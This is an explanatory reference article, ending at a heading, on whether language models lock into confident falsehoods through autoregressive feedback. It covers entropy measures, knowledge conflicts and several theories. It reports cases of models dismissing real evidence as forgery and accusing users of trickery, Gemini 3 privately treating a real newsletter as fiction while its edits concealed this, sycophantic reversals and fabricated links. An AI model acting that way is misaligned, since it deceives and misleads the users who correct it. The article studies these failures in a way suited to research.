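# Self-stabilisation in autoregressive generation: can a language model lock into a confident falsehood?

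## How a language model writes, and what locking in would mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes one small piece of text at a time and uses each piece as input for the next. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. Because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, a feedback loop is possible. If the model confidently states something false, that sentence could make similar sentences more likely, so that the error persists even after the user or a document contradicts it. This proposed process is called self-stabilisation, and its proposed result, the persistence of the error despite contradiction, is called lock-in. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the feedback loop is what makes such errors persist.

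A well-known case dates from November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, told the model that the year was 2025. According to his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it "refused to believe" him and kept inventing reasons why he must be playing a trick. It called the articles and images he gave it from 2025 fakes, argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated, and listed the "dead giveaways". When he supplied results from Google Image Search, it picked out tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and conceded. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it apologised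 afterwards. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that users on X replied with their own attempts to convince language models of plain facts, such as who held political office.

The review also relays a report by Alice Blair on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. Blair writes a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its working notes before answering, the model decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and took GPT-5, by then a real OpenAI model, to be made up. Its edits gave no hint of this. Another user, Williawa, reported that the model doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions in the coding tool Cursor. It sometimes doubted its web search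 results too, so searching, which had settled the matter for Karpathy, did not always do so.

A more recent example comes from a clip that the content creator Husk posted on 13 September 2026, which Landymore (2026) described in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The voice answered three, spelled the word out correctly letter by letter, and repeated that there were three, although there are four. Husk kept objecting. At one point the voice said "Alright", but when he asked whether it now agreed, it replied that the number was still three. It also said that its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, saying that the voice was an older model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* explains that the voice model passes questions that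 need web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model in the background. The employee said it had not done so in the clip, so the episode is evidence about GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6.

### One token at a time

The pieces in which a model writes are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, puts a token at about four characters, so that 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. (In text, then, a word like "seventeen" reaches a model as one or a few chunks and not as nine letters, which is one reason why letter-counting goes wrong.)

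A language model writes each token in two steps. First, the model turns all the input so far into a list of probabilities for the next token. Google gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The dog jumped over the", for which the list might begin with "fence" at 0.77, "ledge" at 0.12 and "blanket" at 0.03. The same input always yields the same list. Second, the software picks one token from the list, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. It then adds that token to the input and repeats both steps.

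Developers can adjust the randomness of the draw with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the developer sets top-p to 0.5, only the first two stay in the draw. A false word can thus enter a text because the model rates it most probable or because the draw selects a less probable token. A temperature of zero prevents only the second kind of error and may cause others. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or weaker reasoning.

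Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer y is then

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The chain rule of probability gives the chance of an answer as the chance of its first token given the prompt, times the chance of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the last token. In the example, the model gives "ledge" a probability of 0.12. If it then gives "and" a probability of 0.5, the chance of the pair "ledge and" is 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.06.

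The model conditions on both the prompt and the earlier part of the answer, which are on the same side of the bar in this formula. Once the software has picked "ledge", the model conditions on that word just as it would have on "fence", and the text doesn't show that "ledge" had a probability of only 12%. Someone reading only the text therefore can't distinguish a statement the model made with a probability near 50% from one it made with a probability of 99%. The model could in principle recover the difference, because the words before the choice are still there and still imply the same probabilities. Whether models do this is an empirical question.

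The chain rule does not imply the feedback loop. It is an identity that holds for any sequence of random events, so it allows earlier tokens to affect later ones but does not specify how strongly or in which direction. After a false sentence, a model might well give a correction a higher probability than a second false sentence, depending on its training.

### Prior, supplied context and own text

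What a model asserts depends on its prior, the supplied context and its own text. Its prior is what it would answer from training alone, with no evidence supplied. The supplied context is everything that others give it, including instructions, documents, search results and the user's messages. Its own text is what it has already written in the same answer or conversation, including extended reasoning, which many models write to work through a problem before they give a final answer. In Blair's case, the false premise was in the reasoning, so a user who read only the finished edits would have seen nothing wrong.

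A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's prior and the supplied context give different answers. Google tells developers to expect such conflicts from Gemini 3. If a prompt states something false, such as that crabs are fictional, the model may disregard the prompt and fall back on its training data. Google suggests declaring the supplied text the only source of truth for the session. In the crab example the prior is right and the prompt is wrong, while Karpathy had the reverse situation. The two cases can be hard for the model to distinguish, because in both a user presents something that conflicts with the training data.

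Tools change the balance by changing the supplied context. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* is a thread on Google's developer forum about an earlier model. A user reported that the consumer web version gave the correct date, while the version in AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, gave the date as May 2024. Another participant attributed the difference to tools, saying that the web version could search for or look up the date.

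The kind of model also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues a document the way such documents usually go, and writers seldom retract in one paragraph what they asserted in the one before. Developers then train the model further, on conversations, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, until it works as an assistant. The public mostly uses these post-trained models. The later training can make a model more or less deferential to its user, and it can teach the model to check its work.

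It can also alter the prior. Blair suspects that something like this happened to Gemini 3 because Google gave it too much reinforcement learning (training by reward) on test-like tasks, which left it too likely to treat any situation as a test. Given a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65%. If she is right, its doubts about the date came partly from a learned tendency to treat situations as tests, and not just from a shortage of text about 2025. Her evidence is a set of her own conversations, so this remains a conjecture.

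### Three questions inside one

Not every false statement is a candidate for lock-in. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another post on Google's forum, a user describes a coding agent that offered reference links for a website. Every link the user checked led to an error page because the agent had made it up. This was ordinary fabrication, and lock-in would begin only if the agent kept defending the links after the user reported the errors. When a model does hold to a false claim against contrary evidence, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy, there are three separate things to find out.

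**Does the prior override the supplied context at the first assertion?** At that point, the model has written nothing on the subject that could sustain an error. If it already answers "2024" with a genuine article from 2025 in its input, the error doesn't require a feedback loop. Blair's report gives some support to this explanation, because the system prompt stated the date from the outset and the doubts arose during a routine editing job. The evidence is ambiguous, however, because extended reasoning is also generated text, in which one doubtful sentence can lead to the next. Karpathy thought he might have received an early version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt carried an old date, part of the supplied context supported the false answer, and the conflict was between two supplied sources as well as between evidence and prior.

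**Does the assertion then sustain itself?** The test is whether the false answer is more probable with the earlier assertion in the text than without it, all else being equal. Persistence alone can't settle this, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may be relying on its earlier answers or reaching the same answer independently each time. The "seventeen" clip provides some weak evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that when Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question in July 2026, when the model was new, it answered "two". An answer that differs between conversations but stays the same within one suggests that something in the conversation is sustaining it. However, the two clips were made two months apart, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The model's own text in the September clip was also conflicting, since it contained both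 the claim of three and a correct spelling with all four e's.

**Is the confidence unwarranted?** Some persistence is desirable, because users can fake articles and screenshots, and a model that dropped its view at every objection would drop true views too. Persistence is a fault when the model is more certain than its inputs justify, as it plainly was in the date case. People always use a model after its training data end, so a model with data through 2024 has reason to expect a later year, and the "dead giveaways" of forgery that the model listed were features of real Wikipedia entries. The spelling case did not even involve a disputed fact about the outside world.

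Gemini 3 had a wider tendency of this sort. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* cites its results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also records whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than any earlier model. Of the rest, it answered 88% wrongly instead of declining, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For Gemini 3 Pro, that comes to about 41 wrong answers and 6 refusals in every 100 questions. The reported measure does not involve contradicting the model, so the figures are evidence about its confidence but not about whether its errors sustain themselves. Confidence is also hard to measure, because a model's certainty about the next word can differ from its certainty about the fact.

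### A worked illustration

A small calculation helps to keep the first two questions apart. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let L be the log-odds of the false answer over the supported one, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Zero means that the two are equally likely, and a positive value favours the false answer. Then suppose that

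L = a − e + kn

Here a is the pull of the prior towards the false answer, e is the weight of the supplied evidence against it, n is the number of times the model has already asserted the falsehood, and k is the weight each assertion adds. If the model must give one answer or the other, the probability of the false one is 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

If a = 2, e = 3 and k = 1.5, the evidence outweighs the prior. Before the model has said anything, L is −1 and the false answer has a probability of 27%. If the model happens to sample the false answer, n becomes 1, L rises to 0.5, and the false answer has a probability of 62% the next time the question comes up. After a second false assertion, L is 2 and the probability is 88%. The evidence has not changed, so the increase comes entirely from the model's own earlier assertions.

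With a = 5, e = 3 and k = 0, L is 2 from the start, so the false answer has a probability of 88% on every occasion and the model's own text has no effect.

With a = 2, e = 3 and k = 0.3, the false answer starts at 27% again but rises only to 33% after one false assertion and 40% after two. It becomes the more likely answer only after four in a row, which is rare. The last column below gives the chance of three in a row, calculated by multiplying the probabilities at each step.

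| Setting | No false assertion yet | After one | After two | Chance that the first three answers are all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining (a = 2, e = 3, k = 1.5) | 27% | 62% | 88% | 15% |
| Strong prior (a = 5, e = 3, k = 0) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 68% |
| Weak feedback (a = 2, e = 3, k = 0.3) | 27% | 33% | 40% | 4% |

Suppose someone posts a conversation in which a model gives the false answer three times against good evidence. The self-sustaining setting and the strong-prior setting can both produce this same transcript, and in both the third answer had a probability of 88%, so a reader cannot tell from the transcript which was at work. The frequency of stubborn conversations on social media doesn't settle it either, because people post the stubborn ones and leave out the rest. If someone deleted the model's earlier answers and asked again, the probability of the false answer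 would fall to 27% in the self-sustaining setting but stay at 88% in the strong-prior setting. Experiments that estimate k use this difference.

The way an episode ends can be just as uninformative about what sustained the error. After two false assertions, raising e from 3 to 5 brings either of these settings back to even odds, and a large enough rise in e will overcome either a strong prior or a run of false assertions. The web search that overturned Gemini 3's denials supplied new evidence from a source that the model may weigh more heavily than a user's pictures. Karpathy's story shows that the error was reversible, but not what had sustained it.

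The formula is crude in treating the weight of the evidence as fixed, since Gemini 3's replies to Karpathy attacked the evidence itself. Once a model has written that an article is a forgery, the article may count for less in the rest of the conversation. In that case, the model's own text lowers e rather than adding to kn. A strong prior can have the same effect, and up to a point this is reasonable, since anyone who is sure that the year is 2024 should suspect an article dated 2025. ChatGPT's voice mode offers a milder example. After it claimed that it could run a timer, Husk played it a recording in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it could not. It took in the recording but explained it away, replying, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, that Altman meant "some voice models".

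Each setting corresponds to a view about lock-in. One view is that writing a false statement makes the model more likely to repeat it. In that case k is large, and the first assertion is dangerous because a chance error can become settled. Another view is that the falsehood is decided before the writing begins. Then k is close to zero, either a is large or the model gives e too little weight, and the model repeats the falsehood because it makes the same choice again each time.

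The remaining view is that models usually recover, and often give way too easily. On this view k is small, and the main question is what a model accepts as evidence. If a user's bare objection carries a lot of weight, it will dislodge true answers as well as false ones. The review that quotes Karpathy's story of a model that would not budge also criticises the same model for "a willingness to glaze or reverse itself" ("glaze" is slang for flatter). The two failings can occur together. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user showed the model a picture from a security camera, and it told him that the year on the picture was wrong. He played along and eventually persuaded it that he came from the future. It still placed itself in April 2024, but accepted that he was somehow sending it information from 2025.

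## First view: a false statement, once written, keeps itself going

A language model learns from text that people wrote, but as it answers a question, a growing share of the text it reads is its own. Supporters of the first view think this mismatch drives the feedback loop. Ivan Phan, an independent researcher, named the loop "autoregressive self-stabilisation" in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* (2026). The paper is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments, and Phan describes its core predictions as untested. Phan acknowledges that other researchers had already described how errors can lead to more errors as a model builds on them. Phan adds an explanation of why the loop is hard to leave after post-training, and proposes a way to detect it.

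### Own text as evidence

The clearest argument for such a loop comes from a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. Nostalgebraist asks the reader to imagine a document whose author claims to be a leading physicist in an obscure field and names a certain numerical method as the state of the art. A reader who has never heard of the method can still draw two conclusions. The document will go on treating the method as the standard, and the method probably is the standard, because an expert would know. (A commenter objected that experts talk up their favourite methods. Nostalgebraist accepted this as a flaw in the example but not in the argument.)

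Training consists largely of passages like this one, which contain facts that the model could not have predicted but can use to predict what comes next. The model therefore learns to treat the text so far as information about the world. That habit misleads it when it wrote the text itself. If it picks a method's name at random from several plausible ones, the name provides no information about physics, yet the model processes it much as it would process the physicist's statement. Nostalgebraist allows for some exceptions in reasoning, where writing out a step can help the model recall something it had learned but would otherwise have missed.

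This gives a reason to expect a positive k, the weight that each of the model's own assertions adds in the earlier illustration. Suppose that ordinary writers are twice as likely to state something when it is true as when it is false. One statement should raise the log-odds that it is true by ln 2, or about 0.7. If experts are nine times as likely, the increase is ln 9, or about 2.2. For a statement that the model has just drawn from its own uncertainty, the correct increase is zero. A false answer that starts at 27% would rise to 42% if the model treated its own statement like an ordinary writer's, and to 77% if it treated the statement like an expert's. The numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the increase depends heavily on whose writing the text resembles.

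On this argument, post-training makes things worse because it teaches the model to write as an ideal expert would, and an ideal expert would already know the answer and have no reason to write "I was wrong, the answer is Q". Human raters also find it harder to reward "I don't know" at the right moments than to reward correct answers, because they have to find out what the model knows as well as what is true. Nostalgebraist doesn't consider this difficulty fundamental and suggests a second round of training, on the model's own answers, that encourages caution wherever those answers were wrong or inconsistent.

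The argument holds only if post-training gives no clear signal against the habit, and some post-training does. Another commenter pointed to a published sample from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In it, the model began a sentence that required a mathematical quantity it had not yet worked out, then stopped and computed the quantity instead of making it up. This shows the model avoiding a fabrication, which is easier than retracting one it has already written.

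### From one word to a committed answer

Phan describes a model answering a question about a study of which it has no reliable knowledge. Before the first word, many continuations are possible, including an admission of ignorance. Once the model writes "The study was published in 2019 and found", it has presupposed that the study exists, so a sentence doubting its existence would fit badly. Each further detail excludes more alternatives, and the probabilities for the next token concentrate on fewer candidates. The model is then no longer uncertain about how to continue, although its uncertainty about the study is unchanged.

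Phan thinks that the same loop runs in every answer, including correct ones. It helps when the model has the relevant knowledge, the task prompts the model to use it, and the context contains enough to connect the task to that knowledge. A correct first statement then supports the next. If any of these conditions fails, the loop builds on a bad start in the same way. Fluency and consistency therefore don't indicate whether an answer is true.

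Phan contrasts language models with the psychologist Willem Levelt's model of human speech, in which a speaker forms a meaning before choosing the words. Phan argues that a language model has no such stage, and that its words "construct the concept". Supporters of the second view would dispute this, because if the model's internal state already favours a particular answer when it has read the question, the first word only reflects that preference. Phan's argument is most plausible for questions on which the model has no settled answer, because a random draw can then determine which answer it gives.

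A more speculative part of the account is that confident wording may activate patterns inside the model associated with calm and certainty, which would then favour more confident wording. Phan presents this as a separate hypothesis, and the argument about words does not depend on it.

### Why post-training might close the way back

Phan compares the model's situation to a landscape in which high ground represents unresolved uncertainty. A base model with no good answer spreads its probability across many weak continuations, as if on a broad plateau. If it writes something false, its training doesn't reward staying confident, and the later text may drift back to being noncommittal. Phan doesn't call this correction, because the base model's commitment to the statement fades without the model having detected a mistake.

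During post-training, developers reward answers that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a program trained to imitate the raters) scores highly. Raters and reward models both tend to favour confident answers. To retract a confident claim, the model would have to produce the sort of hesitant text that training has discouraged. Phan concludes that post-training may make the loop "practically irreversible", although it did not create it.

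The evidence for this landscape is indirect. The evidence that base models drift back comes from a 2019 study by He and colleagues of models much smaller than today's, and Phan grants that nobody knows whether larger models do the same. Phan also relies on experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened patterns associated with emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Weakening the warm emotions made the model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree), but also harsher. Phan infers that post-training left no stable state of honest uncertainty, so a model pushed away from one fault slides into another. However, the experimenters changed the model's internal numerical values, not its earlier words, so their results provide evidence about the shape of the landscape but almost none about whether a written falsehood keeps itself going.

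Rewarding confidence is also different from rewarding persistence. Raters who like confident answers may also like a model that promptly concedes when a user produces a document. Phan's theory allows for this, because it counts sycophancy as another way for a model to move from uncertainty to confidence, by agreeing with the user. Phan predicts that social pressure will lead to agreement and that gaps in knowledge will lead to fabrication. Both conditions are present when a user contradicts a fabricated claim. The theory provides no way to predict which will prevail, so it is compatible with a model that keeps defending the claim and with one that concedes.

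### Two kinds of entropy

Phan's proposed test compares two measures of uncertainty. Entropy is a number that is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Token entropy is the entropy of the list of probabilities for the next token:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate at position t. Four equally likely candidates give an entropy of 2 bits. If one candidate has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

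Token entropy treats every difference in wording as a difference, so a model that hesitates between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris" looks uncertain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and add up the probabilities in each group. The entropy of the groups is then

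SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x)

where x is the question, the sum runs over the meanings c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of all answers with that meaning. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (50%), "It's Paris" (40%) or "London" (10%). Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Once the first two are merged, the probabilities are 90% and 10% and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

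A second language model decides which answers belong together by judging whether each implies the other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined the method and added a version for models whose probabilities are not public. This version uses each group's share of the sampled answers in place of its probability, so anyone who can ask the same question ten times can estimate semantic entropy. The estimate depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these into separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers agreed.

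### Four invented dates

Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known study appeared, and the model has no real information. It gives 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 a probability of 25% each, and for simplicity, the rest of its sentence is always the same. After "The study was published in", the token entropy is 2 bits. The software draws 2019. The next words, perhaps "and found that", are then almost certain, and if the year comes up again, the model will nearly always repeat 2019, so token entropy is now close to zero. But if someone asks the original question again in fresh conversations, the model will give all four years about equally often, so semantic entropy is still 2 bits.

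Phan proposes this gap between low token entropy after the commitment and high semantic entropy as the signature of self-stabilisation. If the model had learned the date, both measures would be low. Phan expects both to be high in a base model, and expects a post-trained model to show the gap. A single confident sentence looks the same whether the date is learned or invented, so only repeated sampling can distinguish the two. An honest, qualified answer can also show the gap, for instance if each sample gives slightly different weight to the same considerations. Phan would therefore also look for a spike in token entropy just before the commitment, and check whether the sampled answers are unrelated inventions or variations on one judgement.

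The gap is weaker evidence of a harmful loop than it may seem. Semantic entropy is measured over answers sampled from the question, so it stays at 2 bits however much of one answer has been written. If a researcher kept the words "published in 2019" and sampled only what came after them, the samples would agree on 2019 and their semantic entropy would also be close to zero. The fall in token entropy follows from the chain rule for entropy, by which the uncertainty about a whole answer is the sum of the average uncertainties at each token. The 2 bits of uncertainty about the year appear where the year is chosen, and any writer who stays consistent with that choice will show the same fall afterwards.

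A novelist choosing among four equally good names for a character has 2 bits of uncertainty at the first mention and almost none afterwards, but can still change the name if an editor objects. The same gap in a model's uncertainty can show that the model made something up and then stayed consistent, but not whether it would keep to 2019 after seeing the study's title page.

### A wrong answer that never varies

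Phan concedes that the signature applies only to invented answers that vary between samples. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data and repeats it every time, both entropies are low, and Phan classes this as a different kind of failure. The table extends the example to a model that gives one year 97% and three others 1% each.

| What lies behind the answer | Token entropy at the year | Token entropy afterwards | Semantic entropy |
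|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the correct year | 0.24 bits | near 0 | 0.24 bits |
| No knowledge, four equally likely years | 2 bits | near 0 | 2 bits |
| A strong prior for a wrong year | 0.24 bits | near 0 | 0.24 bits |

The first and last rows are identical, so neither measure can distinguish a strong false prior from knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and write that it is not suited to "consistent errors learned from the training data". *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) likewise gives a consistently wrong model a semantic entropy of zero. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in reasoning, where a model can commit early to a wrong approach and reach the same wrong answer in every sample.

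*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) illustrates the limit with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models learn misconceptions from human-written text and repeat them with little variation.

This matters for Gemini 3's doubts about the date, which several users encountered independently. A model that returns to the same false belief in separate conversations probably has a strong prior, and then Phan's signature would be absent even if the model's own text was making the error worse. The loop could still exist, because Nostalgebraist's argument requires only that the model treat its own statement as testimony, wherever the statement came from. But if a strong prior already makes the false answer nearly certain, a loop can't make it much more likely.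 The most striking reports of stubbornness may come from cases where the prior is strong and the signature is therefore hardest to see.

### From inventing to resisting evidence

In Phan's example of the study, the prompt contains nothing that contradicts the invented year. For lock-in, the model must also keep to its false statement when a document or a correction contradicts it. Phan supports this further claim partly by analogy with a classic experiment in which infants who have reached several times for a toy in one place keep reaching there even after watching someone move it. Phan suggests that post-trained models may likewise lack a way to interrupt a response they have begun. The analogy describes lock-in well, but it can't show that models are subject to it.

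Phan also cites work by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), who fitted a model of decision-making to the choices of more than 30 language models in 55,000 games. One parameter compares the weight of early and late evidence. Without extended reasoning, several models gave early evidence much more weight, and Phan reads this as early commitments overwhelming later information. As Phan describes it, however, the parameter concerns the order of the evidence and does not isolate the effect of the models' own statements. The bias also shrank with extended reasoning, when it should have grown if each sentence of reasoning deepened a commitment. Phan replies that reasoning mainly improved the use of evidence already gathered and did much less to improve the gathering of new evidence, but failing to gather evidence is a different limitation from clinging to a first answer.

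Debates between models come closer to what lock-in requires. Phan reports that Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models how confident they were of winning and found that the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the rounds, even as opponents argued against them. When the researchers told the models that their chances were exactly 50%, confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%. This fits the first view, since the models grew more confident in their side as they wrote more speeches for it. But the debates also fill the context with an opponent's arguments and give the model a side to defend. Attributing the rise to the model's own speeches would require a comparison without them.

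Phan reads *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) as a compatible account that describes self-stabilisation in the language of thermodynamics, but the two accounts conflict. Bhatt compares some falsehoods to a "high-energy state", in which a model must suppress the supplied context to "assert a prior-based falsehood". In Phan's landscape, the false statement is instead at a low point, where the model comes to rest. Bhatt also traces the falsehood to the prior and measures how much the supplied context changes the probability of an answer. A low score means the answer would have been about as likely without the context, which would fit the second view at least as well as the first.

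Bhatt reports an experimental result that Phan counts as direct evidence. Bhatt generated several explanations of why a claim was true and measured how many words they shared, expecting that false claims would produce less consistent explanations. The measure did not help separate false claims from true ones. Bhatt suggests that the model builds its explanation on the false claim and so "doubles down" on it. But the task was to explain why the claim was true, and a model can do that coherently for a false claim and still reject the claim when asked whether it is correct.

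### Stable and wrong

A different kind of support comes from Okutomi's *False Fixed Points* (first posted in October 2025 and since extended), which argues that some errors may be as stable as correct answers. A fixed point is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance, and a false fixed point is one that is wrong. Many researchers instead expect confident errors to be fragile. Bhatt, for example, proposes that a false claim should change its truth value under rewording sooner than a fact does.

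Okutomi borrows a model from control engineering, in which a system tracks a changing quantity from noisy observations. Without the noise, the update is

new estimate = A × old estimate + K × (observation − H × old estimate)

A is the system's model of how the quantity changes, H converts the estimate into a predicted observation, and K, the gain, sets how strongly a prediction error corrects the estimate. Each step multiplies the existing error by Φ = A − KH. If Φ is between −1 and 1 (or, with several quantities, if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1), errors cannot grow without limit and the loop is stable. Okutomi points out that a stable loop may still settle around a wrong state.

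The equations don't produce this on their own. If the system's expectations are right and its observations unbiased, its errors average out to zero. It settles in the wrong place only if its expectations are wrong or its observations are biased, and Okutomi lists wrong expectations among the things the model omits. An invented example shows the effect of including them. Let u be the system's estimate of the current year minus 2024, and let every observation give the correct year, 2025, so that the true value of u is 1. Take H = 1.

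Suppose the system wrongly predicts that the date will slip back towards 2024 (A = 0.5) and gives little weight to observations (K = 0.1). Each step turns u into 0.5u + 0.1(1 − u), which is 0.4u + 0.1. The estimate settles at about 0.17, early in 2024, even though every observation is correct. If someone sets it to the correct value of 1, it falls to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.22, and continues back towards 0.17. With a correct prediction (A = 1) and a higher gain (K = 0.6), each step turns u into 0.4u + 0.6, and the estimate settles at 1. Φ is 0.4 in both cases, so both systems recover from a disturbance at the same rate, although only the second settles at the correct value.

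The error in this example looks much like lock-in, but the system has written nothing. It stays near 2024 because of its wrong expectation and low gain, which correspond to a strong prior and a weak response to evidence. Mathematically, a stable estimate can be false, but this is no reason to explain such an error by a loop through the model's own text rather than by a prior that was there from the start.

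Okutomi then tested for fragility in three models with public weights, using short yes-or-no factual questions. Okutomi added a little random noise to the numerical form in which the model receives each question, 40 times per question, and measured how far the model's internal state moved relative to the noise. If confident errors are fragile, the state should move further on questions the model answers confidently but wrongly than on those it answers confidently and correctly.

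| Model | Extra movement for confidently wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

Okutomi treated any difference within 10% as too small to matter. By that standard, the Llama and Qwen models showed no meaningful gap, and the DeepSeek result was inconclusive because its interval extends past 10%. Two smaller models gave similar results. Okutomi also reworded questions without changing their meaning, and the internal state moved somewhat more for wrong answers than for right ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average shift was 0.221 for wrong answers and 0.196 for right ones, a difference of about 13%. Okutomi calls such gaps small, and the 10% margin was set for the noise test, but the rewording results are weaker evidence than the noise results against wrong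 answers being more fragile.

In a separate experiment with 532 questions, Okutomi tried to reduce confident errors in GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. When the model had to answer every question, 21.1% of its answers were confidently wrong. When it was prompted to check its uncertainty and allowed to abstain, confident errors fell to 6.4% of all questions, mainly because it answered only 57% of them. The share of questions it answered correctly also fell, from 63.9% to 38.5%. A stricter procedure cut confident errors to 1.5% on a held-out set of questions, but the model answered only 13% of them. Abstaining prevents a first false statement, but the experiment doesn't show what happens after a model has made one.

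Okutomi cautions that these results cover only a few fairly small models and short yes-or-no questions, don't extend to long answers or larger systems, and don't establish why a wrong answer would be stable. Okutomi offers two possible mechanisms. A model's internal values may be so large that a small disturbance has little effect, or the model may represent true and false alternatives so similarly that moving from one state to a nearby one doesn't reveal the difference. The experiments added noise to the question, not to the model's own text, and either mechanism could be at work before the model writes anything.

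## Second view: the falsehood is decided before the writing begins

According to the second view, the error arises while the model is processing the prompt, before it writes its first word. Its training favours one answer and the prompt favours another, and the model writes whichever has stronger support. The later sentences explain and defend that answer but don't make it more likely. In the earlier illustration, k is then close to zero and L is a − e, the pull of the prior minus the weight of the evidence. Gemini 3's list of "dead giveaways" would have resulted from its belief about the date without helping to sustain it.

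If this view is right, the error should already appear in the model's first answer, recur when the same prompt is used in a new conversation, and be more common where the prior is stronger. A wrong answer earlier in the conversation should make no difference. Most experiments on knowledge conflicts look only at first answers, so they give information about a and e but not about k.

### Staging a conflict

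To create a knowledge conflict, researchers usually ask a model a question without evidence to find its prior. They then add a passage that supports a different answer, ask again, and count how often the model gives each answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a variant of this method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly from a genuine passage, then used software to replace the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" has relied on its training.

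Their score, the memorisation ratio, is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and pₛ the share in which it gives the substitute. Suppose that in 100 cases a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The 30 other answers don't count, so a model that the conflict merely confuses can still have a low ratio.

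The ratio measures which source the model followed, not whether the answer was true. In most of these tests the prior is right and the passage is wrong, so a model that resists the passage gives the correct answer. Lock-in is the reverse case, in which the model keeps a false prior despite a correct passage. The results apply to lock-in only to the extent that models treat true passages that contradict their training the same way they treat false ones.

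Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, to answer questions and then tested it. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases when trained on one set of questions and up to 75% when trained on another. On questions like those in its training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on one set from 29.5% to 2.6%, so developers can change how much weight a model gives to evidence.

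Later studies found much less resistance. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen et al., 2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a system trained to read many passages at once. Longpre's team had only swapped names, but *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Models followed these passages about 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026).

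### One sentence is usually enough

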